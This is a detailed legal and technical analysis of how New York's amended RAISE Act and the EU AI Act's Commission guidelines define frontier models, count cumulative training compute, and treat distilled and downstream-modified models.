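New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with different definitions from California's. Governor Hochul signed that text on 19 December, after its sponsors agreed to replace most of it the following year. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this practice of "chapter amendments", in which a New York governor signs a bill on condition that lawmakers promptly change it. The replacement passed the Senate in January and the Assembly in March (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

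The two versions differ in more than the cost and distillation tests (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

| Point | Text signed 19 December 2025 | Text signed 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Any AI model | Foundation models only |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Included in the total |
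| Compute cost of the model | More than $100 million | No test |
| Distilled models | Included if made from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million | Not mentioned |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates |
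| Buyer of all rights in a model | Took over the developer's duties | Not mentioned |

The December text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. It therefore seems to have been formally in force for eight days before the amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027. Some accounts from that period can mislead. For example, Levi and colleagues, writing before the final text appeared, still listed the $5 million distillation clause alongside the new revenue test.

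Hochul wrote in her approval message that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine. She also wanted a common standard with California, which Andrews quotes as a "unified benchmark" in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry on one side and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules on the other. These reasons explain why Hochul preferred California's text, but none is specific to distilled models or the cost test.

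The amendment broadened the definition of a frontier model by removing the $100 million cost test, although critics called it a weakening. The December text counted only the cost of the compute in a model's "final training run", at average American cloud prices when training began. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, a run of 1.5 × 10^26 would have cost $75 million and fallen outside the law. Under the amended text, the same run produces a frontier model if the model is general enough to be a foundation model. Falling compute prices will also no longer raise the amount of compute a model needs to qualify.

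The change to the developer test has the opposite effect. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the sponsors argued for using compute costs instead of revenue because many AI developers raise large sums from investors while earning little, and Chinese companies generally have lower revenues. A start-up that spent $150 million on computing for one frontier model would have had all the main duties immediately under the December text, but under the amended text it can avoid most of them until its revenue passes $500 million. Revenue is easier to check in company accounts, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

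### The case for covering distilled models

The December text defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The larger model had to meet both the 10^26 and $100 million tests. The smaller one had to meet only the $5 million cost test, with no minimum number of operations. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the ordinary threshold.

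The argument for the clause is that a student model can inherit most of its teacher's abilities with a small fraction of the teacher's training compute. If the teacher can help someone build a weapon, an equally capable student may be able to as well, and its developer may have run fewer safety tests. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the related example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models fell below California's threshold in 2025 but were much easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models in US government tests. This shows that models below the threshold can have serious weaknesses, but not that distillation caused them.

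DeepSeek was also one of the clause's intended targets, according to Lapowsky's report for the news site Transformer on Hochul's plan to replace the bill with California's wording. An unnamed source complained to Lapowsky that the rewrite had "let China off the hook". The December text doesn't fully support this complaint, because the main duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, including distilled ones. A company that only distilled models would have needed more than sixteen at $6 million each to pass that threshold.

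The clause would also have been difficult to apply. A developer can't know before training whether a student model will match its teacher's capabilities, and the act set no standard for how close the match had to be. A company using another firm's model over the internet may not know how much compute went into it. Much ordinary training data now comes from larger models, so there would also have been disputes over whether training on such synthetic data counted as distillation.

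The $5 million minimum, which an earlier draft lacked, addressed the concern about small users. A commenter on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, the blogger Zvi's reading of the bill, pointed out that without the minimum, the bill could have counted a few hundred dollars' worth of distillation by an intern at a hedge fund that had already spent $100 million on specialised models. Zvi, who supported the bill, doubted that many distilled models would meet the final test. He cited an estimate from OpenAI's o3-pro model that there were probably none in 2025, which is weak evidence but fits the narrow wording.

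The distillation clause addressed a real weakness of compute thresholds, but it would mostly have affected companies that were already large developers. The December text required them to have a written safety protocol before deploying each frontier model, including a distilled one that met the cost test. It also prohibited them from deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the definitions California and New York now share, a laboratory can distil its largest model into a cheaper version and sell it to far more people without having to publish a transparency report for it, as long as the cheaper version's own training stays at or below 10^26 operations.

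## What counts as cumulative training compute under the EU AI Act?

The EU counts more of the computing behind a model than California or New York does, and it gives more detailed guidance on what to count. Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the article doesn't define "cumulative".

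According to Recital 111 in the Act's preamble, as published on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the total covers work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they can't impose duties. Recital 111 still matters because it includes synthetic data, which California's and New York's laws do not mention.

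Most of the detail on what counts as cumulative training compute is in Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In July 2025 the Commission approved only the content of a draft. It formally adopted the guidelines that November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), an entry in a legal database. The entry, last updated in May 2026, mentions no later revision and describes the same thresholds, lifecycle rule and estimation methods as the July text. The annex headings are a more reliable guide than the paragraph numbers, because the July text defines training compute in paragraphs 118 and 119 but its own cross-references point to 115 and 116.

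The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consolidated text of July 2026 on the AI Act Service Desk shows no amendment to Article 51, which sets the Act's own threshold.

### A presumption that the provider can contest

The Act's duties apply to the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider whose model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider may include arguments in the notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk.

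The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A provider whose model uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute could argue that the model is well behind the most advanced ones, using benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished. The Commission will consider how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so this argument should be more likely to succeed at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than at 10^26.

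The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards don't count as such an argument, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks and that the provider can use those safeguards to meet its duties. Contesting the presumption doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

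Disputing the compute count is different from rebutting the presumption of systemic risk. If a provider can show that its total is 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold, the presumption doesn't apply, although the Commission could still designate the model on other grounds.

### Two meanings of "training compute"

For ordinary general-purpose models, the Commission uses "training compute" to mean only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For models with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that category, the term means the wider cumulative total.

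The narrow meaning applies to a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training compute exceeds that figure and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech would not qualify. Orrick notes that the consultation paper had proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models were unrepresentative, because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research.

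The two meanings can give quite different totals. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP

A trillion of those tokens come from the company's own unpublished model, which has 70 billion parameters. Generating them took

2 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The model falls just below the lower threshold because only the 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP counts toward it, not the cumulative total of about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The cumulative total would matter only if it came near 10^25 FLOP.

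The Commission does not explain the difference directly, but it says it wanted conditions that are simple to check, because many companies must work out whether they are providers of general-purpose models. Tracing the origin of every synthetic sample is much harder than multiplying parameters by tokens. Companies near 10^25 FLOP are fewer and have more staff to do this tracing.

The narrow meaning doesn't make clear whether generating rollouts for reinforcement learning counts. Generating a rollout doesn't change the model's parameters, but the update that follows depends on it, so a provider could argue either way about whether the generation contributes "directly". The cumulative total mostly avoids this problem.

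### What the provider must include

As a general rule, the Commission says providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It declined to write an exhaustive list of what counts because training methods vary widely and change quickly.

This rule differs slightly from the recital, which is based on what an activity was intended to do. The guidelines add that any compute directly contributing to parameter updates counts, so safety training is included. Under the recital alone, a provider could argue that fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests does not count, because it was not intended to make the model more capable. In a study for the Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues advised against exempting safety training, arguing that it is often hard to tell apart from capability training and that safety techniques can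 themselves improve a model's capabilities.

Cumulative training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples the provider discards. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. It must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

Counting the compute used to generate discarded synthetic data can decide whether a model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters is trained on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider used a private model with 400 billion parameters to generate 20 trillion tokens and kept 2 trillion of them for the training set. Generating all 20 trillion took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, of which the kept tokens account for 1.6 × 10^24. The Commission's rule counts all the generated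 tokens, so the total is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. Counting only the kept tokens would give 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

Erben and colleagues object that filtering makes the compute counted for a sample arbitrary. One developer may generate ten answers to get a good one and another may generate a hundred, so two similar samples can take very different amounts of compute. But a developer presumably filters more strictly because it expects better data and a better model. If so, the extra compute contributes to capabilities, which the threshold is meant to approximate. Counting this compute is harder when a provider buys private data from another company. The rule makes no exception for bought data, but the buyer may not know how many samples the seller rejected or how large the seller's model was.

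The same rule would presumably cover rollouts, which providers rarely publish, although the annex doesn't mention them. Discarded rollouts would then count too, as they probably do in California and New York.

Read literally, the rule could also count the compute a chatbot uses to answer customers. If a provider trains on its model's past conversations with customers, those conversations are private synthetic data, even though the provider originally used the compute to serve the customers. Counting all of that compute would be absurd, particularly if it included every conversation the provider decided not to train on. The recital gives a basis for excluding it, because the provider didn't use that compute with the intention of improving the model.

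A provider that averages the weights of two models, or starts training from existing weights instead of random numbers, must include the compute used to train those weights in the new model's total. For example, if it averages two independently trained models that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model's cumulative training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission gives no separate reason for this rule, but it follows from the general one, since the earlier training contributed to what the merged model can do. The rule may overstate that contribution, as Erben and colleagues point out that merging two models usually improves capabilities by much less than one would expect from their combined compute.

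The annex also doesn't explain how to count compute when the merged models share a history. Suppose a provider makes two copies of a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, trains each with another 8 × 10^23, and merges them. Adding the full histories of both copies gives 1.76 × 10^25, but that counts the original training twice. The provider performed only 9.6 × 10^24 operations. Counting the original training once is the better reading, because Article 51 refers to computation "used", and the provider performed those operations only once. Erben and colleagues recommend the same approach.

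### What the provider can leave out

The Commission lists six kinds of compute that providers do not have to count, and notes that the list may change as technology changes. It gives reasons for only some of these exclusions.

**Public synthetic data** is exempt because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for a provider that collects text from the internet and can't tell which pages a model wrote, but the exemption also covers a provider that generated the data itself and knows exactly how much compute it used, where the reason is weaker. In the example above, publishing the 2 trillion tokens would apparently remove the compute used to generate them from the total, reducing it from 2.3 × 10^25 to 7.2 × 10^24. Competitors could then use the data too, which would deter many companies from publishing it. The guidelines don't specify when the data must become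 public, or whether the rejected samples must be published as well.

**Purely diagnostic work**, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), is exempt because it doesn't improve the model. Counting it would also have given providers a reason to test less. If a provider trains the model on conversations its red team produced, the work is no longer purely diagnostic, because those conversations have become training data. Testing twenty saved versions of a model and releasing the best one is harder to classify, because the tests don't change any version but do improve what the public receives, though the compute involved is usually too small to matter.

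Compute used for research and failed experiments doesn't count toward cumulative training compute if the work helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's examples are exploratory projects that lead to better training techniques, and failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the provider discards. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a similar reason for leaving out abandoned versions of a model: the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them.

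This exemption for failed experiments is in some tension with the rule that discarded samples count. A provider might try ten sets of instructions for generating maths problems, produce ten problems with each, and keep only the problems from the best set. It could describe the other ninety problems as nine failed experiments, which don't count, or as discarded data, which does. The Commission's own example of 100 samples looks much the same. A reasonable dividing line is whether the provider was testing a method or producing a training set, but the records for both could be identical.

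Read literally, the exemption also applies only when people learn from the experiments. If AI agents run the experiments and then choose the settings for the next training run, people might not learn anything from them. The experiments would then fall under the general rule, because they contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission probably didn't intend to treat the same experiment differently depending on who ran it.

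Compute used to train the parent model in distillation is exempt from the cumulative total, and the guidelines give no reason. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the general rule, because a distilled model's abilities come largely from its parent. But it has a practical justification, since one parent may have many distilled models and there is no accepted way to divide its training compute among them.

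The exemption covers only the teacher's training. The compute used to generate private outputs for the student still counts. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and it generates 5 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP and training the student takes 9 × 10^23, for a total of 5.9 × 10^24. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 5.6 × 10^25. The short-lived American export rule would have counted the teacher's training if the teacher was unpublished.

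**Training auxiliary models** is exempt too, again without a stated reason. The examples are reward models and value functions. A value function predicts how well an attempt is likely to turn out. Developers often build a reward model from a copy of a large trained model, so counting its full history could count the same pre-training twice. The exemption doesn't mention running a reward model, and the scores it produces shape the parameters of the model being trained, so the compute used to run it probably counts.

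**Recomputed activations** are the easiest exclusion to defend. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the software needs again for the backward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them a second time. The Frontier Model Forum argues that these operations only replace stored information and add nothing to the model's capability. For a model with P parameters, repeating the entire forward pass raises training compute by a third, from about 6P to 8P operations per token. Without the exclusion, a developer short of memory could report 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that another developer trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

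### One model from pre-training onwards

Calculating a cumulative total requires a rule for when one model ends and the next begins. The Commission found it hard to draw this line because developers repeatedly distil, merge and compress their models, so it defined "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. All later development by the provider or on the provider's behalf is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release.

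The provider therefore can't restart the count by giving an update a new name. If it pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, releases it, and then uses another 10^24 FLOP to update it a year later, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so a provider below the threshold has to keep monitoring its total. When another company modifies the model, different rules apply, including a test based on a third of the original model's compute.

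The recital's phrase "prior to deployment" is a weak basis for excluding training after release, because the provider still completes each update before deploying the updated version. If that training didn't count, a provider could release a model early and do the rest of the training afterwards without ever reaching the threshold.

Cumulative training compute can include compute used before pre-training, even though the model's lifecycle starts with pre-training. Compute used to generate synthetic data for pre-training counts if the data stays private, and a provider usually has to generate that data before the run starts. Smaller experimental runs also come before the lifecycle begins, but they are normally exempt as research.

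The rule is less clear when development branches. Suppose a provider makes two copies of a model pre-trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then trains one for programming and the other for medicine, using another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on each. The total is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP for each copy counted separately, including pre-training, or 1.04 × 10^25 for both counted together. California and New York would probably treat the copies separately. Under the EU's lifecycle rule, both copies appear to be the same model, which suggests counting all the compute together. But the medical training contributed nothing to the programming copy's capabilities, so the annex's general rule suggests excluding it from that copy's total. The guidelines don't resolve this conflict, so a provider would be wise to ask the Commission.

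If a company distils its own model, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, into a small one, the annex doesn't count the teacher's training toward the student's compute, so the student may be far below the threshold. But the Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate, and according to BioDiritto's summary, distillation by the same provider is generally part of the same lifecycle. On that reading, the student is a version of the teacher and shares its classification, regardless of how much compute the student itself used.

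The annex confusingly exempts the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". If the two are the same model, its training must count as parameter updates. The phrase may mean only that a provider shouldn't count the same training twice when a model learns from an earlier version of itself. The lifecycle reading seems stronger when a provider builds a student directly from its own teacher. It is weaker if the student has had a large pre-training run of its own, and it doesn't apply when the teacher belongs to another company.

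### How the expert study would count

The Commission took advice from a pool of experts when it wrote the guidelines. Erben and colleagues' study was one result of that work, and its count is narrower in several respects. For any technique whose status is unclear, they ask whether the computation:

1. directly updates the final model's parameters, or
2. creates inputs specific to the model that depend on its current state.

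Compute counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question separates work useful only for this model from work another developer could reuse, such as preparing an ordinary dataset.

The clearest example from Erben and colleagues is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through many possible continuations, then trained on the moves the search recommended. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the move took only 10^11, so counting just the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the positions it produced were suited to the program's current level of play and would have lost much of their value for training a different model. The search should also count under the Commission's rule on private synthetic data.

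The second case concerns Tülu 405B, a language model from AllenAI, which published enough detail about its training to allow a calculation. In one stage, its developers used direct preference optimisation, a method of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers:

- The developers collected answers to a set of prompts, both from outside models and from a saved copy of their own model, called the reference model.
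- Another capable model graded the answers, and the developers paired good ones with bad ones.
- The reference model calculated how likely it would have been to give each answer.
- In training, the developers compared those probabilities with the new model's own and adjusted its parameters accordingly.

Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce the prompts, answers, grades and pairs, because other developers could reuse them. They count the compute for the training itself and for the reference model's probabilities, which are useless for training any other model. Together, these two parts took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one 80,000th of the model's original 4 × 10^25. The stage raised the model's average benchmark score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2, which shows that compute can be a poor measure of improvement after pre-training.

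The example also shows a difficulty with their second question. Some of the answers came from the reference model and depended on its abilities at the time, much as AlphaGo Zero's moves did, but Erben and colleagues still class them as reusable. Written answers are easier to reuse than the moves of a program learning Go, so the distinction is defensible, but developers would often disagree about where to draw it. It is usually easier to establish whether data is public than whether it would help somebody else's model.

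| Type of compute | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples | Excluded if other models could reuse the data |
| Running a distillation teacher | Included if its outputs are private | Included if it supplies probabilities during training; excluded if it only writes reusable text |
| Training a reward model | Excluded | Excluded if the reward model stays fixed; included if the two models train each other |
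| Merging models trained on different data | Compute behind all the merged weights | The same, with any shared training counted once |
| Building a new model from several existing ones | Compute behind all the reused weights | Only the largest amount behind any one of them |
| Small items | No general exemption | No detailed tracking if they total less than 20% |

The Commission's count and that of Erben and colleagues could differ most when a developer builds a new model out of old ones. A "mixture of experts" model contains several subnetworks and uses only some of them for each token. If a developer assembled one from ten existing models trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, the Commission would count 2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would start from 2 × 10^24, a tenth as much, because they reason that the combined model mostly draws on capabilities its parts already had. They admit that developers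 could use this counting method to hide compute, and suggest that regulators reconsider it if that happens.

Erben and colleagues propose a 20% rule to save developers from recording every minor operation. Developers would not have to track techniques in detail if those techniques together used less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asked. The figure is based on measurement error. Two common ways of estimating training compute differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and taking a middle value left an uncertainty of nearly 20%. They argue that smaller amounts fall within this uncertainty anyway, and that a threshold expressed as a power of ten doesn't need such precision.

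That argument holds for a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP but not for one near the 10^25 threshold. A developer whose true total was 1.2 × 10^25 could leave out 19% and report 9.7 × 10^24. The rule could also have exempted a stage almost as large as DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training, which took about 20% of that model's compute. The Commission did not adopt the rule. Providers must estimate the whole amount, though the Commission accepts a margin of error.

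Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred approach to synthetic data conflicts with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation as part of the total. They would treat generating reusable data as a separate activity, like compiling a dataset of human writing, because the data keeps its value and can train many models. The Commission had less freedom to depart from the recital. Its exemption for public data already departs from the wording, and a court might not accept a broader one. The Commission's narrow definition of training compute, however, is close to the study's. It uses almost the same phrase, compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", but applies it only to ordinary general-purpose models.

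## When does modifying someone else's model bring the modifier under the EU rules?

A provider adds the compute from all its own later training to one running total. The Commission's guidelines set a different test for a downstream modifier, meaning a company that changes another provider's model and isn't acting on that provider's behalf. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

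The AI Act doesn't contain the one-third figure. Recital 97 mentions that companies may fine-tune models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when that makes them providers. The European Commission borrowed an idea from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after a major overhaul. Under the Commission's approach, a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is an "indicative criterion" for such a change. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure more like a fixed rule, under which modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

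### Why the threshold is relative

If the original developer trained P parameters on D tokens and a modifier trains all the parameters on D₂ further tokens, the usual estimate puts the modifier's share of the original compute at

6 × P × D₂ / (6 × P × D) = D₂ / D

The number of parameters cancels out, so the modifier passes the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion. The European Commission chose a relative threshold for this reason. Under a fixed threshold, such as the 3 × 10^25 operations in California's vetoed SB 1047, training on the same data could make a company a provider if it modified a large model but not a small one.

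The test is harder to meet, though, when the original model was trained on more data. The Commission's examples include a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens and one with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion. Training on another 5 trillion tokens would add 14% to the first model's compute and 42% to the second's, so only the second modifier would become a provider. This difference may be defensible, since new data probably changes a model less if it has already been trained on a lot, but the Commission doesn't make that argument.

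The compute a modifier must count depends on whether the original model has systemic risk. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier uses the Commission's narrow count, which covers only the compute spent on parameter updates. For a model with systemic risk, the cumulative total seems to apply to both the modification and the original model, so the modifier would also have to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

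It can also be unclear who the modifier is, because many companies fine-tune models through the original provider's online service and never hold the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually and considers control of the weights an important factor. This suggests that the original provider would often count as the modifier.

### When the original figure is unknown

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold:

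- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the original model has systemic risk
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, for any other general-purpose model

These fallbacks are usually stricter than the main test, because most models in each class used more compute than the figure on which the fallback is based. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the main test's threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, ninety times the fallback. At a dollar per 10^18 FLOP, a modifier that knew the original model's training compute could spend $3 million on computing before becoming a provider, compared with $33,000 for one that didn't.

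artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the fallback figures as if they were the general rule, which could mislead a company that knows how much compute the original took.

### Which duties follow

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The provider must document its changes, have a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source releases can be exempt from the documentation and representative requirements.

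The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The guidelines don't expressly limit these duties to the modification. The consultation draft of April 2025 expressly applied them to the whole modified model, which the modifier should assess anew. That is still the more sensible reading, because a company can't test what a modification does without testing the model that contains it.

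When a modification falls below the threshold, it is unclear who must keep the documentation up to date. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider remains responsible, although the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider what they changed. It suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their licences. An open-source provider that adds such terms could lose its exemptions, which depend on letting others modify the model freely.

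### A total above 10^25 without a new provider

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company fine-tunes it with 2.5 × 10^24. The second company has used just under a third of the original compute (2.67 × 10^24), so it doesn't become a provider under the indicative test. But the modified model's total training compute is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

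The annex to the guidelines counts the compute used to train reused weights, so the presumption seems to apply to the modified model. It is much less clear that anyone has to notify the Commission, because the original provider's total includes only work it did or commissioned, and the guidelines' rule on modified models with systemic risk applies only if the original model already had that classification.

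The modifier might still have duties under the Act itself, which contains the 10^25 threshold but not the one-third test. If a company trains an existing model past 10^25 and sells the result under its own name, a court could find that it has developed a model with systemic risk. Orrick also thinks a company could become responsible for a modified model by marketing it under its own name. The Commission could reach the same conclusion without changing its guidelines, because the one-third figure is only indicative and passing 10^25 could be evidence of a significant change in systemic risk.

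This gap is narrow for a single modification. If the original model took B FLOP, a modification below the one-third threshold keeps the total under 4B/3, which can exceed 10^25 only if B is above 7.5 × 10^24. The gap therefore affects only originals between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the modified model's total compute can't exceed about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP.

Within that range, small differences can change a company's duties. If the second company had used 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10^24, it would have become a provider with a total of 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, and would presumably have had all the systemic-risk duties. If it had used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP but had no way to estimate the original model's compute, it would have used 75 times the fallback threshold and become at least an ordinary provider.

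### Three modifiers in turn

In the second case, three unrelated firms successively modify a systemic-risk model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Each adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30% of the original compute. No firm becomes a provider if it knows the original model's training compute, even though together they add 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 90% of that amount.

The guidelines don't specify whether the "original model" is the first model in the chain or the version each firm received. The result here is the same either way. The second firm adds 23% relative to the version it received, and the third adds 19%.

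The argument for adding the three modifications together would be stronger if one company made them all. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't address repeated changes by the same modifier, and advises companies to keep a running total because the Commission emphasises a model's whole lifecycle. On that approach, the company would become a provider at the second modification, when its added compute reached 60% of the original.

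No clause adds the work of independent firms together. If the firms were cooperating, the Commission might treat them as a consortium, in which case the coordinator would usually be the provider. If one firm hired the other two, their work would probably count as the hiring firm's.

This result fits poorly with the Commission's reason for the threshold. The Commission placed systemic-risk duties on firms that make large modifications because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the risk. The original provider is no better able to foresee the combined effect of three modifications, and none of the three firms has to assess it. California's and New York's laws wouldn't fill this gap, because they probably count only the compute each firm has used itself.

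### What the consultation draft proposed

The European Commission's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, would have covered the modifiers in both cases. It set fixed thresholds of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for modifying a general-purpose model and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for modifying one with systemic risk. Each of the three firms above would have been a systemic-risk provider, because 9 × 10^24 is three times the second threshold. Orrick's comparison of the draft with the final text wrongly describes both as using a third of the original model's compute.

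Under the draft, the modifier of a model below 10^25 would also have had the systemic-risk duties if the original compute and the modification together exceeded that figure and the modifier knew or should have known the original amount. This would have covered the company that raised a model from 8 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, included this test because nobody would otherwise have assessed the modified model's systemic risks.

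An industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to drop the combined test. It argued that modifiers might not know the original compute, that a small company could become a systemic-risk provider by making a tiny change, and that companies might avoid minor safety improvements to stay below the threshold. It also asked that companies be allowed to use capability tests as an alternative to compute.

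The point about tiny changes is correct. A company that added 2 × 10^22 FLOP to a model trained with 9.99 × 10^24 would have passed 10^25 after spending about $20,000 on computing, at a dollar per 10^18 operations. But the Commission could have solved this problem by setting a minimum size for the modification. Instead, it removed the combined test and gave no reason in the final guidelines.

AFME's *Consultation Response* (2025), from a European financial-markets association representing banks, argued that fine-tuning was an ordinary part of using a model. It said modifiers should become providers only if they significantly expanded the range of tasks the model could perform or the types of input and output it could handle. AFME agreed that compute was currently the best measure of a modification's size, but warned that many developers don't disclose their compute figures. The German research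 institute FIZ Karlsruhe also doubted that the compute metric was practical without the necessary data.

The draft's lower threshold gave small firms reason to worry, since 3 × 10^21 FLOP would cost about $3,000 at the same price. The relative test removes that problem for a company that knows or can estimate the original model's compute. Otherwise, the company uses a fallback threshold about ten times the draft's figure, in line with the Commission's higher final threshold for general-purpose models.

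### Measuring changes in behaviour

An alternative is to test how differently the modified model behaves. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) sets out how this could work. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

Their preferred method gives the original and modified models scores in four broad cognitive domains, then adds up the differences:

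distance = |change in domain 1| + … + |change in domain 4|

If a modification raised one score by 7 points, raised another by 2, lowered a third by 1 and left the fourth unchanged, the distance would be 10 (7 + 2 + 1). A regulator would treat the model as new if the distance exceeded a threshold, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to set.

One reason for choosing this measure is that successive changes in the same direction add up. If three firms in turn each raised the same score by 4 points, the final model would score 12 points higher than the original. A regulator would see that total only by comparing the final model with the original, and would still have to decide which firm was responsible.

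The study also considers comparing the two models' answers question by question, correcting for chance agreement. This detects narrower changes, because two models can have the same overall scores while getting different questions right. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad scores for general-purpose models because question-by-question results depend heavily on which tests the regulator picks.

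For safety, the main weakness of capability scores is that they don't measure a model's tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. A modifier could remove those refusals without making the model more capable. The study suggests also measuring these tendencies but leaves this for future work.

The paper accepts that testing behaviour could be "moderately burdensome" and that proxies that are easier to measure, including compute, would help. But it calls for experiments to check the proxies first, because some fine-tuning methods change a model more per operation than others, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. The Commission bases its one-third threshold on an expectation that a modification of that size will change the model significantly, not on experiments of this kind.

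### Small modifications and large risks

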